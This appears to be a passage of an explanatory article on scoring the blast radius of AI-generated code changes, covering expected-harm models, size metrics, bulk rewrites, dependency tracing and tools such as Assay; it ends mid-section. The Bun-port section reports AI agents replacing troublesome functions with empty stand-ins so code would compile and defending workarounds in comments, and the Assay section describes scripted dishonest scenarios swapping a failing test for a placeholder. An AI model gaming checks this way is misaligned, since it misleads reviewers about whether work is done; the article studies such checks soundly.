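# Blast-radius assessment for AI-generated code changes: scoring large and infrastructure-touching edits for review

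## What the blast radius of a code change is

The blast radius of a code change is what the change could harm if it is wrong, and how badly. Software organisations estimate it before a change takes effect, mainly to decide whether automated checks are enough or a named person must approve the change first, a requirement known as human authorisation. These estimates matter more now that AI systems write a large share of new code, because at some companies changes arrive faster than people can read them.

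### From an edit to running software

A team keeps one shared copy of a program's source code, the text files from which the program is built. A programmer or an AI system edits a separate copy and submits the edits together for review. This set of edits is a change, called a pull request on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, and a diff at Meta. Automated tests run on the change, and a colleague reads it and may ask for corrections. Once the colleague approves, the author merges the change into the shared code (at Meta, "lands" it).

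A merged change affects users only after deployment, when the company installs the new version in production, the machines that serve real users. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence at Meta: peer review and automated tests, then a staged rollout that includes a canary (a small group of machines or users that gets the new version early), with engineers watching the logs so that they can return quickly to the old version. An incident is a production failure serious enough for the company to record and investigate. One common remedy is a revert, which undoes the change in the code but does not restore anything else, such as customer records that the faulty version deleted.

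Infrastructure as code extends this routine to machines. Engineers write files describing the servers, databases, networks and access permissions they want, and a tool such as Terraform creates them. Before changing anything, Terraform compares the files with what already exists and prints a plan listing what it will create, update, delete or replace. Replacing a resource means deleting it and creating a new one from the same description, and a replacement database normally starts empty. A one-word edit can therefore erase a company's data, even though the reviewer sees it in the same window as a spelling correction.

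### Where the term came from

"Blast radius" described explosions before cloud engineers applied the term to system failures. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) gives an insider account from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In 2006 AWS measured its systems by the percentage of time they were available, but over the following years its engineers paid increasing attention to how much failed at once. The outage that shaped the paper's database began on 21 April 2011, when an error in carrying out a network configuration change made 13% of the storage volumes in one Availability Zone (roughly, one data centre) unavailable. The storage servers repeatedly requested instructions from a central control system and retried when they got none. The retries overloaded the control system, and the disruption spread to storage interfaces across the region.

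Brooker and his co-authors responded by building a database out of very many small, independent cells, each serving only a few clients. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares the design to a ship's bulkheads, the walls that keep a breach in the hull from flooding the whole vessel. Brooker and his colleagues distinguish making outages rare and short from reducing the number of resources and customers that an outage affects, which they call blast radius reduction.

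In that older usage, the blast radius of a system or component is how much else fails when it fails. In code review, the term applies to a single change, but the blast radius still depends on the system around that change. Brooker and colleagues point out that in a system that runs as one unit, a single bad deployment could cause a complete failure. If the same bad code is deployed to one cell of a divided system, it takes down that cell's clients. Two changes with identical text can therefore have very different blast radii, and a reviewer cannot tell them apart from the edited lines alone.

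Definitions also differ on whether to count the worst case or the likely one. Kang (2025), in training slides for AWS, defines blast radius as "the maximum impact that might be sustained" when a system fails. For deciding which changes need human review, the worst case matters, but so does a rough idea of how much less severe an ordinary failure would be.

### Four example changes

Four invented changes help to separate blast radius from the things people confuse it with.

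- Change A renames a function wherever it occurs, across 4,000 files. A codemod, a program that makes the same kind of edit in many files, does the work. This codemod is deterministic: no language model writes any of the edits.
- Change B alters one line in a library that many of the company's services share. The line sets the default timeout, which is how long a service waits for a reply before it gives up.
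- Change C is a Terraform plan that replaces a production database.
- Change D is an AI system's rewrite of one internal module, 3,000 lines long, on which little else depends.

The size of a change is the amount of text it edits. A is the largest, with at least one line edited in each of 4,000 files, and D is the next largest. B edits a single line, and C may come from changing a single setting. An engineer responsible for the consequences would rank them in nearly the reverse order, worrying most about C, then B, and much less about A and D.

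Part of the reason is reach, the set of modules, services, resources or users that a change can affect. B reaches every service that uses the library and has not set its own timeout. D is three thousand times as long but reaches almost nothing outside its module. Reach is also harder to see than size, because a reviewer's screen shows the edited lines and not the code that relies on them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), drawing on earlier studies of reviewers, reports that people easily spot local syntax errors but have trouble predicting side effects on distant modules.

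The probability that a change is wrong is also separate from its blast radius, which describes what happens *if* the change is wrong. A change with an enormous blast radius can be almost certainly fine. The probability is probably highest for D, which consists of thousands of lines of new logic, and lowest for A, where every edit follows one rule and a missed occurrence will often stop the program from building. A change can be wrong even if its code is not faulty. Terraform may carry out C perfectly, but C is still wrong if its author wanted to alter a setting and did not notice that doing so would destroy the database.

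Severity is how bad the effect is for each person or system it reaches. If B makes the timeout too short, many services may give up on some requests that would have succeeded, which is a nuisance for most of their users and an emergency for a few. C may affect fewer services, but those services lose their records. Reversibility is whether the company can undo the harm, and how fast. Engineers can revert B in the time it takes to deploy the old value. Reverting C restores the Terraform file but leaves the new database empty, so recovery depends on whether a backup exists and how old it is.

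An outage at AWS, caused by an operational command and not a code change, shows that a very small action can affect many systems and be slow to reverse. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer on the storage service S3 ran a command on the morning of 28 February 2017 to remove a few servers from a billing subsystem. The engineer had authority to run it and was following an established procedure, but entered one of the inputs incorrectly. The command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported the index of every object S3 stored in the region. This disrupted other AWS services that depended on S3, and even the console that AWS staff used to update the public status page. S3 did not work normally again until 1:54 in the afternoon, more than four hours later, partly because nobody had fully restarted those subsystems in the larger regions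 for many years.

### Expected harm

These properties fit together in a simple model:

expected harm = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the probability that the change is wrong and *H* is the harm if it is. *H* grows with reach (*R*), severity (*S*) and the time to recover (*T*). At its crudest, *H* = *R* × *S* × *T*. Blast radius, as defined above, is part of *H*, mainly *R* and *S*. Reversibility affects *T*. The size of the change is not in the formula and can matter only indirectly, by raising *p* (more lines offer more places for a mistake) or by correlating with a larger *R*.

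An explicit model is useful because people's intuitive judgement about risk is unreliable and there is far too little time to address every potential risk. Brown (2018) starts from these two problems in *Know Thy Enemy*, a talk on the work of Google's reliability engineers. A formula doesn't make people's guesses about its inputs reliable, but it makes them state each guess separately, so that others can dispute it.

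The table applies the model to the four changes at an imaginary company with a million users. All the figures are invented. Severity is the fraction of the service that an affected user loses, and harm is in user-hours of lost service.

| Change | Lines edited | *p* | Users reached | Severity | Hours to recover | Harm if wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename | 4,000 or more | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
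| B: timeout | 1 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| C: database | about 1 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 24 | 24,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| D: rewrite | 3,000 | 20% | 500 | 0.5 | 4 | 1,000 | 200 |

The two smallest changes, B and C, carry nearly all of the expected harm. D is the change most likely to be wrong, but even if it were certain to fail, its expected harm would be 1,000 user-hours, a twentieth of B's. C has a higher expected harm than B unless its chance of being wrong falls below about one in 1,200. The order of A and D is much less reliable, because A would overtake D if the rename were wrong three times in a thousand instead of once. Rough inputs can therefore be enough to rank C above D, but not to rank D above A.

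The product form has weaknesses. A change can usually go wrong in several ways, and a careful estimate would add up *p* × *H* over all of them. The likeliest failure of B is that a few slow services lose some requests. A less likely one is that services retry the requests they abandoned and overload whatever they are calling, much as the storage servers did in 2011. A single average for B would not show the second case separately. *T* is a bigger problem, because if C destroys data that has no backup, the data cannot be recovered and any finite value of *T* is false. Organisations can handle such cases with a hard rule, a condition that sends a change to a person whatever its score.

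Different precautions reduce different terms in the model. Tests and review lower *p*, though Brooker and colleagues note that they cannot bring it to zero. A canary lowers *R* for as long as the new version runs on only a few machines. Backups shorten *T*. After the 2017 outage, AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity. An engineer can still mistype the input, but these limits greatly reduce the damage it can do.

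### Why reviewers now need a score

When a team merges a few changes a day, an experienced colleague can weigh all this informally. Meta's recent figures suggest that this approach is becoming less workable there. Adams and colleagues report that significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in one year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes over 80% of that increase to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a programming task through many steps on their own. Without the agents, diffs per developer would have risen by about 10% at most. If the two growth rates applied to the same diffs, each developer would be producing roughly three times as many lines as a year earlier, but the paper does not make that calculation and the rates may cover different sets of diffs.

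Over the same period, the share of diffs that reviewers looked at within 24 hours fell. Adams and colleagues do not say by how much, but they mention large groups with thousands of diffs waiting. The attribution to AI also needs some caution, because they acknowledge that people use AI in diffs they submit under their own names.

Changes at other companies may not grow in the same way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from coding agents and people, and found that those from Claude and Devin altered significantly more lines on average than human ones. Copilot's altered fewer, and Cursor's did not differ significantly. Some agents, and some ways of using them, produce longer changes. The rise in the number of changes is a stronger reason for scoring than their length, because even a short change takes some of a reviewer's time.

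Meta's response includes RADAR, a system that merges some low-risk diffs without human review so that reviewers can spend their time on the rest. This requires a way to rank changes, and the number of lines is the easiest measure to use. Growth like Meta's makes a fixed limit on lines unreliable. If the typical change doubles in length, the limit will send many more changes to reviewers, whether or not any of them has become more dangerous.

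## Size: lines, files and bulk rewrites

A limit on lines is easy to set because version-control software already counts the lines and files in each change, and counting them requires no knowledge of what the code does. The counts give some indication of how well a person can review a change, but they are badly misleading for bulk edits, where the same number of lines can reflect one decision or thousands.

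### What to count

Researchers who predict which changes contain faults use a small set of counts. *Investigation of Dataset Features for Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Ng and Cheng, 2020) describes those in a much-reused dataset that Kamei and colleagues assembled from six open-source projects: the lines added, the lines deleted, and the numbers of files, directories and subsystems (top-level directories) that a change modifies. An edited line normally counts as one deletion and one addition, so the one-line Change B has a size of 2 if a team adds the two counts.

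None of these numbers shows how evenly the edits fall across the files. For that the dataset has entropy, which Kamei's team adapted from earlier work by Hassan. If *q*ₖ is the share of the edited lines that fall in file *k*, and the change touches *n* files, the entropy is

*E* = −(*q*₁ log₂ *q*₁ + *q*₂ log₂ *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ log₂ *q*ₙ)

*E* is measured in bits. It is zero when every edit falls in one file and reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, when the edits are spread equally across all *n* files.

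Two changes might each edit 100 lines across four files. The concentrated one has 97 lines in one file and one line in each of the other three, while the scattered one has 25 lines in each file.

- Concentrated: 0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(100) ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits
- Scattered: 4 × 0.25 × log₂(4) = 2 bits

Raising 2 to the power of *E* converts the result back into an equivalent number of files, which is 1.2 for the concentrated change and 4 for the scattered one. The two changes have the same line and file counts, although the concentrated one may be just a new function and three places that call it.

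It is less clear whether entropy adds much to the plain counts. *Co-Change Graph Entropy* (2025) reports that entropy has complemented other measures well in defect prediction, but Ng and Cheng's results were less favorable. They trained a small neural network on data from three of the projects, starting with the length of the edited files before the change and the time since those files were last changed. Adding entropy lowered recall, the share of faulty changes that the network caught, in all three projects (from 57% to 46% in Bugzilla, for example). On Mozilla, adding the file and subsystem counts as well raised recall above its starting point. These results are weak evidence either way, because Ng and Cheng report only recall, and a network that flagged every change would have perfect recall.

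### What reviewers miss in large changes

The usual argument for small changes is that reviewers run out of attention. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reviews the earlier research behind this argument. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than one in the last. Bagirov and colleagues saw the same preference for early files in closed-source industrial projects, and other researchers observed less effective review in pull requests with more lines or files.

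Rahman and colleagues then examined 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects and checked which files later needed a bug fix. Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file received a review comment by about 8.7%. Because this compounds, twenty more files would cut the odds by 84%. The effect on bugs was much smaller, with 56.7% of files in first position later needing a fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The rate of later fixes was lowest in pull requests of around ten files and higher in both very small and very large ones. Files that attracted more comments were no less likely to need a fix afterwards.

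The finding about attention is more convincing than the one about bugs. More than half of all the files were later involved in a bug fix, and many of those bugs were probably unrelated to the pull request. The pull requests average only 2.3 files each, so very large ones are a small part of the data.

Salesforce, a business-software company, saw a similar loss of attention when AI tools increased its code output by about 30%. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that pull requests there regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, while the time reviewers spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. They conclude that reviewers had stopped engaging properly with those changes. This is plausible, but they give no count of missed defects, and the article presents the tool Salesforce built in response, which groups related edits by purpose so that reviewers don't have to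 work through them file by file. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that reviewers are also more likely to miss a critical edit when unrelated work surrounds it.

For changes by AI agents, there is evidence on how size relates to acceptance but little on how it relates to defects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Ehsani and colleagues, who found that maintainers merge larger agent pull requests less often. Among the rejected pull requests that they labelled by hand, the most common reasons included reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that a reviewer found a defect.

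Teams that want a fixed limit can use 500 changed lines. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) treats anything longer as a sign of poor review practice. This limit is a convention, since the studies above show that attention declines gradually and do not identify a length at which review stops working. In the expected-harm calculation, length mostly affects how far a review lowers *p*, so approval of a 3,000-line change should reassure a team less than approval of a 30-line one.

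### One decision or four thousand

*Pomona* (2026) describes a Bloomberg agent that submits minor code-quality fixes and is instructed to stay within ten lines. It sometimes exceeded that limit on repetitive work, typically when it applied one rule from ruff, a Python code checker, to a whole file or directory. Such a change is long, but the reviewer mainly has to decide whether that one rule makes sense there. The paper therefore calls for better ways to estimate review effort than size.

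Change A is an extreme case. Its 4,000 edits follow a single rule, so someone who has checked the rule has checked nearly all of them. If a language model did the same job file by file, each edit could go wrong in its own way. If one edit in a thousand were wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 4,000 were right would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, and the change would contain four errors on average. A codemod with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a faulty rule gets all 4,000 edits right 99.9% of the time. A faulty rule may break hundreds of places at once, but the failures look alike and one correction repairs them all. A model's errors are not really independent, because it can repeat the same misunderstanding in many files, so the difference is smaller in practice. It is still large enough to justify treating the two differently, and Meta has separate rules for deterministic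 and AI codemods.

The most effective way to review a bulk rewrite is to review the transformation instead of its output. A codemod, which is a script that edits code, may be fifty lines long, so a person can read it and test it on difficult cases. Reviewing the instructions given to a model is a poor substitute, since the same instructions can produce different edits on each run. Where the task allows, a team can ask the model to write a codemod and review that, which leaves a few decisions to check instead of thousands.

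Sampling takes less reading than checking every edit, but it works much better on codemods than on edits a model makes individually. A random sample of *m* edits contains at least one error with probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ, where *f* is the fraction of edits that are wrong. Suppose a codemod mishandles 5% of occurrences, perhaps because the old name also appears inside text messages. A random sample of 60 edits will include at least one error about 95% of the time. If a model has instead left four isolated errors among 4,000 edits, a sample of 60 will include an error only about 6% of the time. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 2,100 edits, more than half of the change.

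### Splitting by owner at Google

The remaining remedy is to divide a bulk change among the people who own the code. Google has done this for years, as Hyrum Wright describes in *Large-Scale Changes*. He defines a large-scale change as any set of logically related edits that engineers cannot practically submit as one unit. A very large change is likely to conflict with edits that colleagues are making at the same time, and when a test fails, the cause is far harder to find among 10,000 files than among 25.

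The author first writes a short document explaining the reason for the change, estimating how many pieces it will be split into and answering likely questions. The interface's owners review the proposal, then about a dozen experienced engineers discuss it. They approve almost everything and have refused outright only proposals that were dangerous or of very little value, such as switching between British and American spelling. Tools then generate the edits. Google's rule of thumb is that learning these tools is quicker than editing by hand once a change needs more than 500 edits.

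At Google, a system called Rosie splits a bulk rewrite along project and ownership boundaries so that each piece can merge on its own. For each piece, it runs all the tests that depend directly or indirectly on the edited files, then emails a suitable reviewer. Google merges thousands of changes a day this way. The largest series of these changes deleted more than a billion lines in three days.

Splitting large changes did not make reviewers read them carefully. Wright says local owners trust the engineers behind these changes too much and often give the pieces only a cursory look. Google now sends a piece to its local owner only if the review needs local knowledge. The rest can go to a global approver, who knows the particular change well and can approve edits anywhere in the repository. The approver uses pattern-matching tools to approve the pieces that look as expected and reads only the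 anomalies, which come from merge conflicts or faults in the tooling.

So Google in effect reviews the transformation, and splits the output to test and merge it. This process relies on predictable edits. Most large-scale changes at Google barely change what the software does, and Google trusts them enough to ignore tests that have recently been failing at random. A model's free-form edits would vary too much for simple pattern-matching, and a team would have no comparable reason to trust them over a failing test.

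Splitting also makes a size limit easy to evade, even by accident, because each piece is small. Counting the pieces avoids this. Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* requires an author whose refactoring will produce 30 or more separate changes to write a proposal and wait for approval. A team that scores agents' work needs a similar rule, or one agent can submit a 4,000-file rewrite as 400 harmless-looking changes.

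### A million lines in eleven days

Some engineers have already merged model-written changes far too large to read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such change to Bun, a program for running JavaScript whose command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept occurring in Bun. His account is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

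The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner supervised up to about 64 copies of Claude at once, and the change he merged added 1,009,272 lines. Reading it at an assumed 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

Sumner read much of the new code beside the old, but he relied mainly on other checks. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to find faults. They saw the edits but not the reasoning behind them. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version. They make over a million checks on each of the three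 platforms he lists, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped.

When a type of mistake recurred, Sumner corrected the instructions instead of the code. Once, he wanted every part of the program to compile, and the copies of Claude did this by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. They had also begun to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within hours.

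The porting guide resembled a codemod in that a person could review it once and it applied to the whole change. But the model still had to interpret it in every file, and some of those interpretations were wrong. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, and says all of them are fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a self-check on the program's state. The Rust version used a form of assertion that the compiler drops from the release build, so the step still ran in the developers' debug build but not for users. Comparing the two versions side by side is a poor way to catch such a mistake.

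Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices. Nineteen regressions is few for a change of this size, but it is a minimum, since rare faults take time to surface. The port also had two advantages that AI rewrites often lack, and that Change D might lack too: an older program that defined the right behaviour, and a very large set of tests that did not depend on the new code.

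### Repairs that run and are wrong

Even a large set of tests can miss errors if its inputs are too ordinary. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for API migrations, in which a program is adapted to changes in the language or library it relies on. Some of these changes cause no error message. After an upgrade, a program may print "3" where it used to print "Priority.HIGH" and otherwise run normally.

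Chen and colleagues built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. In the main experiments, each repair was chosen from a fixed menu of code fragments, so they could run every possible repair and see which wrong ones passed a given check. With typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one edge case, written from the release note that announced the change, reduced that to 6.5%. With a larger menu, the figures were 28% and 4.5%. Among wrong repairs chosen to match the old output on typical inputs, about 17% passed even with the edge case added.

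They also had models write whole programs. Of the wrong programs that ran cleanly, 52% of those by gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, passed on typical inputs, and the edge case reduced this to 11%. For GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap commercial model, the share fell only from 71% to 48%. GPT-5.6-luna wrote far fewer wrong programs (23 of the 199 that ran cleanly), so its percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch.

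A repair of this kind can be a single expression, so its size score is negligible. In a migration across thousands of files, the same silent error can occur wherever the old behaviour mattered. The number of edge cases to write depends on how many documented changes affect the code, not on how many files the migration touches. Chen and colleagues recommend running the old program on the old version to get the correct answers, as Sumner's tests in effect did. They warn against asking a model which old answers still apply. When they tried this, the model discarded many inputs that would have exposed the change, and the share of wrong repairs that passed rose from 7% to 16%.

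### Declared and actual scope

A team can also check whether a change stayed within its task. Before the work starts, someone lists the files the task should touch. Afterwards, a program marks any other files the change touched as out of scope. If a request to correct a date format leads to edits in the login code, those edits are worth questioning even if they are short.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes an experiment on how to brief coding agents, which included a check for edits outside an expected set of files. Two Claude models carried out ten small tasks in a 600-line practice program. Some runs began with an ordinary request and others with a written contract that named the permitted files, the commands the agent could run and the evidence it had to return. In all 64 runs, the agent touched only files in the expected set and passed tests it had not seen.

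Finding zero violations shows little about whether contracts keep agents within bounds, because the agents without contracts stayed within bounds too. Schmalbach accepts that this question "remains untested". Even if the 64 runs were independent samples of real work, the true violation rate could be as high as about 4.6% (the upper 95% limit). The real uncertainty is greater because the runs repeated ten easy tasks. An AI assistant ran the experiment and drafted the paper, but the scope check compares file names mechanically and does not rely on a model's judgement.

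The contracts improved the agents' reports to reviewers but also made the changes about 45% larger, mostly because the agents wrote more tests. A size limit would have penalized those extra tests.

### The four changes by size

The table counts additions and deletions together. It assumes A edits one line in each file and D replaces every line of a module of ten equally long files. The number of decisions is a rough judgement of how many separate choices a reviewer would have to check.

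| Change | Lines added and deleted | Files | Entropy (bits) | Decisions | Over 500 lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12.0 | 1 | Yes |
| B: timeout | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| C: database | about 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| D: rewrite | 6,000 | 10 | 3.3 | hundreds | Yes |

A 500-line limit sends A and D to a human reviewer but lets through B and C, which carry nearly all of the expected harm. Scoring by entropy is worse because it puts A even further ahead of the rest. Counting decisions works better because it clears A and flags D, the change most likely to be wrong.

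B and C each change about one line, so no method of counting the edits flags them. Both would also pass a scope check, because each change is in a file that its task required. To tell B from a harmless one-line edit, a team has to find out what other code relies on that line.

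## Reach: tracing what depends on the changed code

Change impact analysis is the search for everything else a change can affect. Developers can do part of it by hand, by searching for the name of the function they edited and reading the code that calls it. But those callers have callers of their own, and in a large program the chain soon becomes too long for a person to follow. A tool can trace it in well under a second if the dependencies are visible in the source code.

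### Following dependencies backwards

The standard method has three steps.

1. A tool reads the source code and builds a dependency graph. Each node is a piece of code, such as a function, a file or a module (often a whole directory). An arrow from one node to another means that the first uses the second.
2. The tool marks the nodes that the change edits.
3. It follows the arrows backwards from the marked nodes to whatever uses them, then to whatever uses those, and stops when it finds nothing new.

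Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, write the result as a set. If Δ is the set of modules that a change edits, then

BR(Δ) = Δ ∪ {*m* : a path of arrows leads from *m* to some member of Δ}

The set of modules a change can affect is sometimes called its blast radius. It measures reach only, since it does not show how badly the change could affect each module.

A small online shop might have five modules. The module `web` imports `orders` and `format`, while `orders` and `reports` both import `storage`. If a change edits `storage`, the first step backwards finds `orders` and `reports`, the second finds `web`, and the third finds nothing. So

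BR({storage}) = {storage, orders, reports, web}

which is four modules out of five, or 80%. `format` stays out of the set because `web` uses `format` and not the other way round. A change to `web` reaches only `web` itself, even though `web` relies on three other modules.

### Assay: matching the evidence to the reach

Tiwari and colleagues built Assay to check what coding agents claim about their work. When an agent claims that a module's tests pass, Assay records the command that ran, its result, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text of the module and everything it depends on. Any later edit to that code changes the hash, and the claim expires. The paper proves that the expired claims are exactly those about modules in BR(Δ). An agent can therefore use one calculation to see how far an edit will reach, and the team can use it to see which tests to rerun afterwards.

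Simpler hashes cancel too many claims or too few. Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to four random modules at a time in five open-source repositories. When they hashed the whole repository, every edit cancelled every claim. When they hashed only the module, between 23% and 68% of the claims that should have been cancelled were not, because the edit was in code the module depended on. Hashing the dependencies as well cancelled 7.9% of the claims in FastAPI, a Python web framework, and 81.9% in Gin, a much smaller one written in Go.

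Assay also gives each module a risk score between 0 and 1:

*r*(*m*) = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, fan-in ÷ 10)

A commit is a recorded set of edits, and fan-in is the number of modules that import *m*. FastAPI's `tests` directory had 18 commits and a fan-in of 41, so it scores ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 1 = 0.95. The core package had 38 commits and a fan-in of 171, so it reaches both caps and scores 1.

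Recent commits are a rough measure of instability (*p*), and fan-in is a rough measure of the harm a mistake would do (*H*). Assay adds the two, but expected harm is their product. A library that every service imports and nobody has edited for three months scores 0.5, and so does a module with 20 recent commits that nothing imports, even though a mistake in the library would do far more harm. Assay also caps fan-in, so a module with 10 importers gets the same fan-in score as one with 171.

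The risk score is only one input to the decision about review. Assay also considers how many modules the change reaches and what share of the repository they make up, and it takes the highest risk score among them. From these it assigns one of four levels of required evidence:

- Level 0 requires passing tests on the edited modules.
- Level 1 requires passing tests on every module in reach.
- Level 2 adds a style check and a scan for leaked passwords and keys, and asks for a reviewer who actively looks for faults.
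- Level 3 adds a person's approval.

Each team can change the thresholds. The table shows how modules in the five repositories were classified under the default thresholds, with reach measured as a share of all modules in the repository.

| Measure | Express | Flask | Gin | Axum | FastAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules in total | 35 | 16 | 7 | 90 | 195 |
| Median reach | 5.7% | 6.2% | 57.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
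| Reach at 90th percentile | 8.6% | 87.5% | 71.4% | 91.1% | 1.0% |
| Modules at level 0 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 66 | 149 |
| Modules at level 1 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| Modules at level 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Modules at level 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

The median module in both FastAPI and Axum, a Rust web framework, reaches only itself. Axum's 90th percentile for reach is 91.1% because a few modules are dependencies of nearly all the others. The average reach would describe neither these modules nor the typical ones. Across all five repositories, 39 of the 343 modules need a person's approval and only one is at level 2, so in practice the policy requires either tests alone or a person's approval.

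These are counts of modules, and teams edit some modules much more than others. FastAPI's core package is at level 3 and was also the most frequently edited module, so the share of FastAPI's changes that need human review is probably well above 8 in 195.

An edit to that core package reaches 177 of the 195 modules, or 91%. Most of the 195 are documentation examples, and breaking one harms few people. The graph also covers only the repository, so it omits the many outside programs that run on FastAPI, which a bad release would harm most. Because Assay hashes text, correcting a comment in the core package gives the same reach as rewriting its request handling.

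Before a merge, Assay uses fixed rules, not a language model, to compare the evidence with the required level. Tiwari and colleagues scripted 12 scenarios on a small Python project. Assay accepted the three honest ones and blocked the nine dishonest ones. In one dishonest scenario, the script broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the fault with a placeholder, and got approval from a careless reviewer. Assay still blocked the merge because fewer tests had run than before.

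The scenarios are a modest test, since the same people designed the rules and the attacks. None of the experiments used a model, so the paper has no evidence that agents write better code with Assay or that its rules stop faulty patches from real agents. Tiwari and colleagues leave both questions to a later study. They also did not check whether changes with a larger reach cause more incidents.

### Four ways to find dependencies

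Assay uses static tracing, which reads the source code without running it. This is fast (about half a second for FastAPI's 1,142 files) and covers code that no test exercises. The usual complaint is that it flags too much. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (Yan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work and reports that methods based on program structure tend to produce very large sets of potentially affected code. Static tracing links two functions if one can call the other, even if the call would happen only in a case that never arises.

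Another method records which functions execute while tests or real users run the program. Yan and colleagues describe the resulting sets as more accurate, but recording takes substantial resources and misses any code that those runs don't execute. In Change B, for example, if every reply arrives promptly during the tests, the code that gives up waiting never executes, so the recording contains no sign that the timeout matters.

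The project's commit history can also suggest which files are linked. If 18 of the 20 commits that edited one file also edited a second, the two are probably linked, even if neither mentions the other. New projects have too little history for this, and old patterns can mislead after a redesign. Bulk changes also distort the counts. Change A alone would add nearly 8 million pairs of files to the counts, so a tool that mines history should exclude such commits.

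Language models are the newest method. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) compared static tracing with two ways of adding a model in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*. They took 263 bug-fix commits from 22 Java projects and labelled each edited piece of code by hand, as either fixing the bug itself or becoming necessary because of the fix. Each method had to predict the second kind of edit from the first. Precision is the share of a method's predictions that were right, and recall is the share of the necessary edits that it found.

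| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Static tracing, one step | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| Static tracing, then one prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Static tracing, then three Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 32.9% | 33.8% |

The three agents took a median of 11 seconds and cost less than a US cent per commit. RIPPLE, an earlier tool that combines dependency tracing with GPT-4o, reached 28.2% precision and 36.3% recall on a different sample. Its evaluation used looser matching, under which the three agents reach 37.8% precision and 38.0% recall. Models did badly without a static trace to start from. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-5 had a median F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of zero, so it named no correct items for at least half of the commits.

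These numbers understate how well the methods would judge blast radius. Stengg and colleagues count code as affected only if developers had to edit it, so flagging a service that needs no edit but now fails more often, as many would after Change B, counts as a false alarm. Their static trace also covered only direct users and direct dependencies, while BR(Δ) follows every path to its end. The human labels were uncertain too, because the sets that three experienced labellers chose overlapped by only 56% on average. The models also could not search the repository, as coding agents normally can, so a current agent might do better.

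Some tools rank the code a change might affect instead of returning an unranked set. Athena, by Yan and colleagues, combines a dependency graph with a neural network's measure of code similarity. In 81% of 4,405 tasks, its first ten suggestions included at least one affected method. That would help a developer find the next place to edit, but it is little evidence that the list is complete, which a team needs to know before it skips human review.

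Stengg and colleagues tested neither recorded runs nor project history, so their results cannot rank all four methods. The single prompt to Gemini doubled precision, mainly by deleting items from the static set, and recall fell slightly. When a team is deciding whether a person must review a change, omitting an affected service is usually worse than including an unaffected one. The results therefore suggest that a team can use a model safely by letting it add modules to the static set but not remove any.

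### Giving the information to agents

An agent given a list of the code its edit might break could check that code before submitting the change. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) evaluates a version of this idea, using a tool of the same name. The tool builds a graph of a Python project's functions, classes, files and tests, then writes a text file that lists the relevant tests for each source file. After making a fix, the agent looks up the files it edited and runs the tests listed for them.

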